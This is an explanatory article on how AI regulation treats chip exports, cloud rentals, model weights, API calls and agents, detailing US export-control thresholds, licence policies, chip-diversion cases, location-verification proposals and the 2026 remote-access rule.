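# How AI regulation separates chip shipments, cloud training, model downloads, API calls and agents' actions

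## The five events and the questions that separate them

Governments regulate artificial intelligence at several points between the sale of a computer chip and the actions of a program running on such chips. Export controls restrict who may buy the most powerful chips. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that train very large models. Other rules, some in force and some only proposed, cover people who rent out computing power, publish a finished model or deploy one. Each rule attaches a duty to a thing or event, such as a shipment, a service or an act, which is called its regulatory object. Ansari (2026) uses the term this way in *Beyond Training* when asking which controls remain available once "the regulatory object shifts from the training run to the inference call".

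Five events recur in AI regulation: a chip changes hands; a customer trains a model on rented machines; someone copies or downloads the model; someone sends a request to a hosted copy of it; and a system built on the model acts. Each event brings somebody closer to using a powerful AI system, but a rule that works well for one can be useless or absurd for another, mostly because the events work differently.

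### One system, from the chip to a flour order

Suppose a chip company in California sells ten thousand AI accelerators to a firm that runs a data centre in Norway. An accelerator is a chip that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. US export rules rate accelerators mainly by total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The Norwegian firm receives physical goods, installs them in servers, and from then on decides what runs on them.

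A developer in Seattle now rents several thousand of the chips for three months to train a model. The developer sends code and data over the network and the data centre supplies machine time, so nothing physical moves this time. At the end, the developer has a newly created file.

That file holds the model's weights. A language model is a long calculation whose results depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and before training those numbers are close to random. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, lets the model predict the next fragment, and computes a score L for how wrong the prediction was. It then shifts each weight w a little in the direction that lowers the score:

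w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many times on fresh text, and the model's abilities develop through the accumulated changes to its weights, without anyone programming them in directly. Developers and regulators commonly describe the scale of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic calculation.

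Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the training data or the developer's help, so copying the weights is a separate event. The Seattle developer might send a copy to a second data centre in Japan, license one to a business partner, or put the weights on a public website, which would make the model open-weight. The files are large but manageable. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 as an open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for these adjustable numbers), according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At two bytes per parameter, that comes to 5.6 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Running the model takes far more equipment than storing it. After the copy, both sides have the complete model, and the original holder has lost only exclusivity.

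Most people who use a model never hold its weights. They send requests to the provider's machines, where the weights stay, and get outputs back. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and users usually access it through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program can send requests to another. An API call is one such request. A provider can run the model on one problem many times or let it reason at great length, and Ansari notes that the computation required sometimes approaches that of a small training run.

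Finally, a bakery in Bergen buys an ordering assistant from a software company, which built it on the hosted model. The assistant is an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools that change things outside the conversation. The software company's program sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs. The program runs that tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns something that ends the task. In this case the agent opens a stock file, finds that flour is low, orders two tonnes from a mill and updates the file. The mill will deliver the flour and send a bill. It has no contract with the developer in Seattle and may never have heard of it.

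Ansari attributes an agent's capability to the program around the model "as much as" to the model itself. *Regulating AI Agents (2026)* makes the narrower and seemingly safer claim that a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only when someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular environment. It also holds that some other risks, such as the generation of prohibited content, are easier to handle once, in the model, than separately in every product built on it. Regulating a single event would therefore miss some risks, even for a single agent.

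The story now includes a chip seller, a data-centre operator, a developer, a software company, a bakery and a mill. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI (2026)* groups the parties that handle the model into developers, who train it; deployers, who adapt it to some purpose; and users, who generate output from it. None of them has complete information. The bakery knows exactly what the agent is for but very little about where the model tends to fail, and roughly the reverse is true of the developer.

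### The minimum of export law

Much of the argument over these events concerns export control, a body of law that developed around goods. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to control civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses.

The basic unit is the item, which BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations* defines as "commodities, software, and technology". A commodity is almost any physical article, and technology here means, roughly, the know-how needed to develop, make or use something. The definition leaves out services, meaning work done for a customer who receives no item. This omission has had large consequences, which the law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing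 Capabilities (2026)*, traces to a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009. The opinion concluded that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud falls outside the EAR, and BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. BIS took a similar view of software that a company hosts in the United States and foreigners use from abroad. No export occurs so long as the users cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. On this reading, selling the accelerators to Norway is an export, but renting them out afterwards is not.

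BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so sending a file abroad can qualify. If the Norwegian firm later sends its accelerators to a buyer in another foreign country, that is a re-export. Selling them to another firm in Norway is an in-country transfer, a category that also covers a change of use with no change of owner.

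A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even though nothing crosses a border. "Foreign person" excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected groups such as refugees. A release can occur without handing anything over. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. If an engineer in Seattle on a temporary work visa reads controlled source code on a colleague's screen, that can be a deemed export. The definition does not cover sharing only the compiled, machine-executable program, which lawyers call object code.

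Which items face restrictions depends first on the Commerce Control List. It has ten numbered categories and five lettered groups, and an item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) begins with one of each. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. In January 2025 BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models under 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology. BIS never enforced that framework and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but the agency had shown that it could fit weights into its list of items. Whether an exporter needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for a given export or other regulated activity, also depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use, so an entry on the list does not by itself forbid anything.

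An end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on intended use. A recent example is the November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The government's concern is the computing service, but the licence requirement applies to the chip. BIS's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and knowledge can be inferred from wilful avoidance of the facts.

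In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, by 369 votes to 22, that would let BIS regulate remote access itself, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers (Wise, 2026). BIS could then regulate the service directly rather than through the hardware.

### Six questions

A regulator can use the legal distinction between items and services to work out which statute applies, but not whether a licence, a reporting duty or a ban would achieve anything. Six practical questions help more with that.

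1. **What changes hands?** It may be an object, a file, machine time or a few paragraphs of text. When an agent acts, the recipient may get no part of the AI system at all, only an order or an altered record.

2. **Who has custody afterwards?** Custody means possession that lets the holder use a thing without the supplier's continuing consent. US export law already contains something close to this idea. Under the BIS rules, sending unclassified software abroad is not an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to a set standard and does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country. Passing on the decryption key, however, can require the same permission as passing on the software, if the sender knows that an unauthorised release would follow. The scrambled file can cross the border freely because its holder cannot use it.

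3. **Can the supplier withdraw it?** Two things are worth keeping apart here: stopping future use, and recovering what the recipient already has. A provider of hosted models can do the former very fast. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off two models for every customer in the world after a US order required licences for foreign users, whom, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, it could not quickly tell apart from domestic ones. The answers that customers had already received stayed with them.

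4. **Can the recipient copy it?** If so, a limit on the number of recipients holds only as long as each of them keeps to it. One careless or hostile recipient is enough.

5. **Who can observe the event?** Observation includes seeing that something happened, knowing who is on the other side, and knowing what it is for, and one party may manage the first without the other two. Ansari contrasts the customers of large training jobs, who tend to be identifiable and to commit to long runs, with API traffic, which arrives in huge numbers of small requests that programs often generate automatically. The purpose is usually the hardest part. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports (2026)* points out that if US law came to restrict what cloud customers may do with rented computing power, somebody would have to verify how they used it.

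6. **In what unit can a regulator measure it?** Chips come in units of performance and training runs in FLOP. It is much less obvious what the right unit is for an agent's actions, since one bank transfer may matter more than a million file edits.

The answer to the last question can determine whether a threshold is effective. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Neither threshold counts inference. Ansari argues that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, so they don't show how common this substitution is. If it is possible, a developer can stay under a limit on one event, such as training,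 by doing more of another, such as inference.

### A delivered chip and a single API call

When an accelerator is shipped to Norway, the buyer takes custody of it on delivery, and the seller cannot get it back unless the buyer cooperates. The buyer cannot copy it, since that would take a leading-edge chip factory. The seller, the carrier and customs officials can all see the shipment and count what is in it, but they see nothing more once the chip is in a server.

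A licence before shipment suits these facts well because the seller loses full control once the chips leave, and a single decision covers years of use. Officials can also limit quantities. A chip rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 made it a condition that total shipments of a product to China and Macau stay at or below half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. The seller cannot police later use, so the same rule requires the recipient to screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

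An API call is the opposite in nearly every respect. The bakery's agent gets a few lines of text, which it can keep and copy, but it doesn't get custody of the model. The provider sees the request, can log it, and can refuse the next one. Licensing each call would be absurd because a call is over in seconds, the next one follows at once, and each conveys very little. A continuing duty on the provider makes more sense, such as checking who customers are, watching for patterns of misuse and closing accounts. The same duty would require almost nothing of the chip seller, which has no account to close and no requests to read.

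The provider's information is also limited. It can read what the agent sends and still not know whether the sender is really a bakery, or really in Bergen. And a rule applied to each call separately would miss activity that is visible only across many calls, such as distillation, in which someone collects enough of a model's outputs to train another model with some of the same abilities.

Some of these answers could change with the technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox (2026)* urges governments to fund trials of hardware-enabled controls, including chips that can attest to facts about themselves, starting with voluntary adoption on next-generation products. If a chip could prove where it was, or would stop working unless its permit was periodically renewed, its seller or a regulator would keep some of the control over it that an API provider has over an account. Export licensing would then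 no longer be the last chance to refuse access.

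## Shipping a chip

A chip shipment is the easiest of the five events to write a rule about, because officials can count the chips and the buyer cannot copy them. Officials can estimate how much computing power is leaving the country by multiplying the number of chips by the computing power of each. Few companies can design a competitive accelerator, and fewer can manufacture one. Nvidia, the largest seller, relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

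### Measuring a chip

The technical notes to ECCN 3A090 define total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. The 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Manufacturers' published speeds already include it, so in practice the calculation is the speed on the data sheet times the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by the length stops a chip from looking twice as powerful merely because its numbers are half as long.

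Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The rule uses this "dense" speed and doesn't count the figure twice as high that Nvidia also advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip many zeros. The newer GB300's published speeds give 2,500 × 16 = 40,000 with 16-bit numbers and 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 with 4-bit numbers. The rule uses the highest result, so its TPP is 60,000. That is nearly four times the H100's, although the GB300 is only about two and a half times as fast for 16-bit work.

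A limit on TPP alone would invite sellers to offer the same power in a larger number of smaller chips. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern transistor designs. An H100 has 814 square millimetres and a density of a little over 19. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reorganised the entry into two paragraphs, with these thresholds:

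| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Both paragraphs exempt chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

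Sharp thresholds make compliance easy to check, but they also let companies design chips that fall just below them. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it just misses both rows of 3A090.b. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway, citing the speed of its memory and of its connections to other chips, neither of which TPP measures. Both matter a good deal, because a model generating text has to read its weights from memory repeatedly, and the processor often waits for them.

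### A licence decision

Suppose a Californian chip company receives an order for 1,000 H100s. Its export office first has to establish whether US law applies, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and they may go from there to a server factory and on to the customer without entering the United States. BIS can still regulate them through its foreign direct product rule. A foreign-made item can fall under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on that equipment. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law firm analysis, notes that the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

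Classifying a chip is mostly arithmetic. The H100 falls under 3A090.a, and a server containing it falls under 4A090, a parallel entry for computers. Classification is harder for a factory that makes a chip to another company's design and cannot be sure what the chip is for. BIS tells such factories to presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centres. The November rule left them fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

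Whether a shipment needs a licence also depends on its destination. BIS's unenforced diffusion framework extended the licence requirement for 3A090.a chips to the whole world, and a February correction in the Federal Register (2025) repeated it. Morrison Foerster explain that the November rule went back to the earlier country groups, D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes). The rule also added five more countries. A shipment to China needs a licence because of its destination, while one to Norway does not. Some recipients get better terms than the usual ones for their country. For example, BIS has approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive advanced chips there without a licence.

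The company must also check who is buying. A shipment to any country can be unlawful if the customer is on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements, or if the chips are for a military end use. The order also needs a licence if the Norwegian buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even though the chips will stay in Norway. This headquarters test dates from the 2023 rule, but BIS had to confirm it on 31 May 2026. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) described a possible 18-month enforcement gap in which Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, though officials disputed that there had been a gap. Morrison Foerster describe a wider lack of clarity after May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the diffusion framework but did not repeal it.

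If the order needs a licence, the application must state the chips' combined TPP, according to the rules as posted on CustomsMobile in August 2026. For 1,000 H100s that is about 15.8 million. Officials then apply a review policy, which often decides the outcome. The policy may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case judgement.

### Selling to China with conditions

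Until January 2026, BIS's default was to refuse licenses to ship chips like the H100 to buyers in China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some of these chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The rule's examples are the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X. The H200 pairs the H100's processor with faster memory, so it has the same TPP as the H100. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit, while the GB300 far exceeds it.

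The volume cap, half of a seller's US shipments, is calculated separately for each product, in total TPP since its launch. The cap is a ratio with no fixed maximum, so every further US sale raises the allowance. If US customers had bought a million H200s, half a million could go to China. BIS says the conditions should keep the destination's advanced computing from exceeding US capabilities or supply. A ratio serves that aim, but it does much less to limit what a Chinese laboratory can do with the chips it gets. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from chips for US users.

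Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the deal. It may test a sample it picks from each batch. Because the new policy covers only exports from the United States, chips made in Taiwan must be shipped there before going to China. A re-export from another country, such as from a warehouse in Singapore, still faces a presumption of denial.

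Other conditions concern what happens after delivery. The exporter must describe the recipient's customer screening and the site's physical security, and list intended remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran and several other places. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the recipient nor its customers will pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. The exporter depends largely on what the recipient says about its future conduct, because nobody can test that before shipment the way a laboratory can test a chip's capabilities.

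Oddly, the rule allows case-by-case review of an H200 going to a Chinese company's data centre in China, but applies a presumption of denial if the chip is going to the same company's data centre in Malaysia. Perhaps BIS wanted sales to go through the one channel with laboratory tests and a volume cap, but the stricter policy applies to the site that US inspectors would find easier to visit.

BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year. An agency can handle that many, which is one advantage of regulating shipments, since a single application can cover thousands of chips.

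### Five more countries

In November 2026 BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because, it says, these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible responses include import restrictions and a less favourable status under export rules.

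The licence requirement does not apply to companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, provided that the exporter or other supplier reports the transaction. A US cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. This is presumably because a US parent has more to lose from a breach and is within easy reach of US courts. But the exemption treats nationality as a proxy for trustworthiness and gives US firms a commercial advantage unrelated to diversion.

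The burden on everyone else depends on how quickly BIS handles applications. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*, a law firm's review of January 2025 to June 2026, reports that processing slowed amid staff turnover and a government shutdown. It also reports a renewed focus on enforcement.

### Chips that go somewhere else

Diversion usually starts with a sale that looks lawful. A seller ships servers to a company in a country where the rules are lighter. That company, or someone who buys from it, sends them on to China without a licence. This re-export is illegal, but the original seller may be several transactions removed from it.

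The strongest evidence comes from criminal cases, which involve fairly modest amounts by industry standards. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. That total includes attempts, so we can't tell from it how many chips arrived. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with sending 400 older Nvidia A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the indictment, investigators disrupted two further shipments, of H100s and H200s.

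Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is a much larger and much less settled case. The reporting is mainly Bloomberg's, relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s in November 2025, worth about $787 million, or some $45,000 each. Measured by TPP, they are equivalent to around 66,000 H100s. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in June 2025 and has since had the Commerce Department's permission to send it only parts and replacements. The trade records and Nvidia's account are hard to reconcile unless the chips came through other companies or left Nvidia before the ban.

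Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything in place. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment.

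The US government has confirmed that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The inquiry began in 2024, and in June 2025 officials made an in-person check at Megaspeed in Singapore alongside local police, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The supposed transfers to China remain allegations, and The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) describes them that way. A record of chips being imported into Malaysia doesn't prove that any reached China, and neither does a wrong count, which shows that someone's records were incomplete. Sending the chips to Malaysia did not by itself make the import unlawful, because BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement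 for that destination at the time.

The case shows how hard it is to regulate by counting chips, even if every chip turns out to be where it should be. Nvidia knows how many chips it makes, but it sells many of them to companies that build servers and sell those on. It therefore relies on its partners' records to know who ends up with the chips. Customs officers see only shipments that cross a border, so they miss a resale inside Malaysia. US law may require a licence for that resale, but no official is there to check for one.

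### Asking a chip where it is

One remedy is to have chips report their location after delivery. Satellite positioning works badly indoors and is easy to fake, so the leading proposals estimate location from the time a message takes to travel.

A chip with this feature holds a secret cryptographic key. A "landmark" server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The signature shows that the right chip replied, and the random number prevents it from preparing an answer in advance. The server measures the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance d in kilometres has a firm upper limit:

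d ≤ 100 × t

If a seller says its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from one of them within 3 milliseconds, that chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but nobody can make the signal travel faster. Networks also add delays, so the method cannot identify the building a chip is in, or often even the city. It can rule out China if the server is close enough to the declared site.

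A thief who extracted the chip's key could have another device answer the location check from the right place. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't answer, so a regulator has to decide whether it was stolen or is down for maintenance. A check every few weeks would probably catch a chip that was moved away permanently, but not one that was falsely reported as delivered, unless the seller had to register it on delivery.

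The Chip Security Act, which dates from May 2025, would require something similar, though not necessarily pings. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Secretary a year after enactment to make exporters secure covered chips with a mechanism that can reliably verify whether the chips have been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals as the options. Commerce's choice matters because attestations would rely on companies' statements about their own stock, and the Megaspeed dispute is about whether such statements were right.

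Inspections have a weakness too. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so a company could move hardware before the auditors arrive. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, also thinks the deadlines are far too long. The first objection seems right on its face, because servers fit in a lorry and an announced visit shows only where they were that day.

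The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm this, so the claim rests on Foster's word. It is still plausible, because the basic method needs a protected key and a clock. The harder problem is keeping the method secure against someone who has the chip and wants to defeat the tracking.

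Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress nearly always approves. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add it and two other chip bills to the defence act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the move in early December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December 2026. It includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of press reports. As of 9 December, neither chamber had held its final vote, so the Act was not yet law.

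Location checks would close much of the gap that smugglers use, but they would not reveal who is using a chip. A GB300 in Johor could pass every location check while training a model for a company in Shenzhen. The November rule's end-use control on data centres is aimed at that possibility.

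## Renting computing power abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can often rent one in another country. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* gives an early example from the Financial Times. US rules barred iFlytek, a Chinese speech-technology company, from buying Nvidia's A100 chips, but it could still rent them through third parties.

Renting may now be a major source of China's computing power. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, cites reports that Chinese customers could have remote use of the equivalent of 670,000 H100s in 2026. IAPS estimates that this would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60 per cent, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from all other sources. The reported figure could be very inaccurate, and it does not separate training from other uses. But even a tenth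 of it would far exceed the several thousand chips that $160 million would have bought in the Hao Global smuggling case.

### Why a rental was not an export

In October 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received a letter asking whether export rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that rented computing capacity fell outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

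A provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The provider was also not the exporter if the customer took the results abroad. When a customer trains a model, those results include the finished weights. Giving the customer non-public software or technical instructions for using the service could still be an export, but according to the letter, the necessary software was generally open source.

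BIS did keep one restriction on the service itself. A US person needed a licence for any work they knew would directly assist missile programmes in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. This applied even if no item changed hands.

BIS had allowed some computers abroad on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely. This condition was harder to apply to cloud providers, which pool their machines and give each job to whichever ones are free, so it may be impossible to tell who used which computer. BIS decided that in such cases the condition did not apply to cloud services. A provider could therefore avoid the restriction on a machine by adding it to a pool.

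The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to hosted software.

The United States restricts AI chips because of the calculations they can do, and a tenant gets the benefit of those calculations without owning the chip. The opinions make more sense for an export control meant to keep an object out of the wrong hands. The tenant doesn't have custody of the chip, and the data centre can end the rental at any moment, but this matters less once a training run has finished and the tenant has downloaded the weights.

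Successive governments knew about the gap but did little to close it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the Biden administration took limited steps towards restricting cloud access in its diffusion framework, which was not enforced. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate.

### A duty attached to the chip

BIS's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it. Renting out a chip is still not an export in itself, but the new duty covers the chip's later use as well as its supply.

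The end-use control in the new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a supplier to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring a chip for a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will give companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country the use of a great deal of computing power, directly or indirectly. The control also covers a company based elsewhere if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. BIS applies the control according to the customer's headquarters and to data centres "wherever located", although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

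The control covers chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090, and associated software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory. Export rules often disregard US parts that make up only a small share of a foreign-made product, which is known as the *de minimis* rule. Morrison Foerster explains that suppliers who build the chips into a foreign-made product cannot use this rule to avoid the control if they know of a prohibited use.

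Suppose the Norwegian firm's ten thousand accelerators are GB300s, and all its customers are European when it buys them. The Californian seller needs no licence under section 744.24 if it has no reason to expect customers from elsewhere. A year later, a Singaporean company that belongs to a group headquartered in Shenzhen asks to rent 300 of the chips for four months. The Norwegian firm needs a US licence to accept, even though no chip would move or change owner, because an in-country transfer includes a change of use and BIS counts starting this service as such a change. It would need the licence even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

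The ultimate-parent test stops a Chinese group from avoiding the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary. The test depends on where companies are headquartered rather than on anyone's citizenship, so it would not cover a start-up with no parent company that Chinese engineers founded and run from Singapore. A company with a large Chinese shareholder is harder to classify. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control, which may be difficult if the shares are held through a chain of holding companies.

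BIS will review licence applications case by case, but the licensing policy of January 2026 presumes denial for chips going to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia. The company may therefore find it easier to rent a chip there than to own one.

### Twelve million TPP

A volume of computing power counts as significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate, or combined, TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

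12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

Two hundred GB300s would cost about $9 million at the price implied by the Malaysian trade records in the Megaspeed case. The Singapore company's 300 chips total 18 million TPP, well over the limit, although they are only 3 per cent of the Norwegian data centre.

The limit is low by the standards of large AI developers. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 200 GB300s perform about 2 × 10^17 operations a second, so they would need about 19 months to reach the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Calculating with fewer bits would be faster, but a developer trying to train a leading model would still want many more chips. The limit is high enough for university-sized projects and for adapting an existing model.

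An aggregate limit also avoids the difficulty that defeated the old access condition in 2009. The data centre's operator needs to know how much capacity a customer can use, which it already tracks for billing, and doesn't have to work out which chip ran the customer's job.

However, TPP measures a machine's speed without accounting for how long a customer uses it. A customer with 190 GB300s for a year stays under the limit, while one with 210 for a week exceeds it, although the first gets nearly fifty times as much computing. For training, the total number of operations would be a better measure, but TPP is easier to check before a contract starts, when nobody yet knows how long the customer will stay or how heavily they will use the chips.

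A customer might also try to split a large rental among several data centres. BIS therefore adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Norwegian firm runs a second site in Sweden as part of the same pool, 150 GB300s at each site count as 300.

It is less clear what happens when the sites belong to unrelated companies. To reach 10^25 FLOP in three months on the assumptions above, a developer would need about 1,270 GB300s, or seven rentals of just under 200 each, and would have to connect the sites itself. Training across distant sites is awkward because the machines must keep exchanging updates to the weights, but exchanging them less often reduces the traffic. A regulator might well regard the seven sites as linked once they were training one model,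 but each operator would see only its own tenant and might not know about the other six sites.

It is also not entirely clear whether different customers' rentals count together towards the limit. BIS's summary of the rule refers to volumes supplied to "companies", while its more detailed explanation refers to access for "an entity". If two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 150 GB300s at the same data centre, the summary suggests a total of 300, while the explanation suggests two separate rentals below the limit. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves customers from D:5 countries and Macau, and they call how capacity is counted towards the threshold a key issue for public comment. Until BIS clarifies the rule, a cautious operator will probably count all customers together.

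### Recommenders, hosted models and existing customers

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to predict which product, video or post a person is likely to choose. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exception lets Chinese retailers and social media companies keep using US chips for much of their ordinary business abroad, but it also makes the rule harder to enforce. Recommendation systems and language models run on the same accelerators, so a customer could declare a recommendation system and run a language model. The data centre would have to know something about the work as well as the customer, but according to the 2008 letter to BIS, providers could not see which programs their customers ran.

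The rules treat running a finished language model differently from running a recommender. BIS says in its summary that the aim is to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models, but its explanation of the new control also includes computing power that can be used for "training or running" them. So if a Chinese company rents 300 GB300s to serve its own chatbot, the data centre seems to need a licence, just as it would for training.

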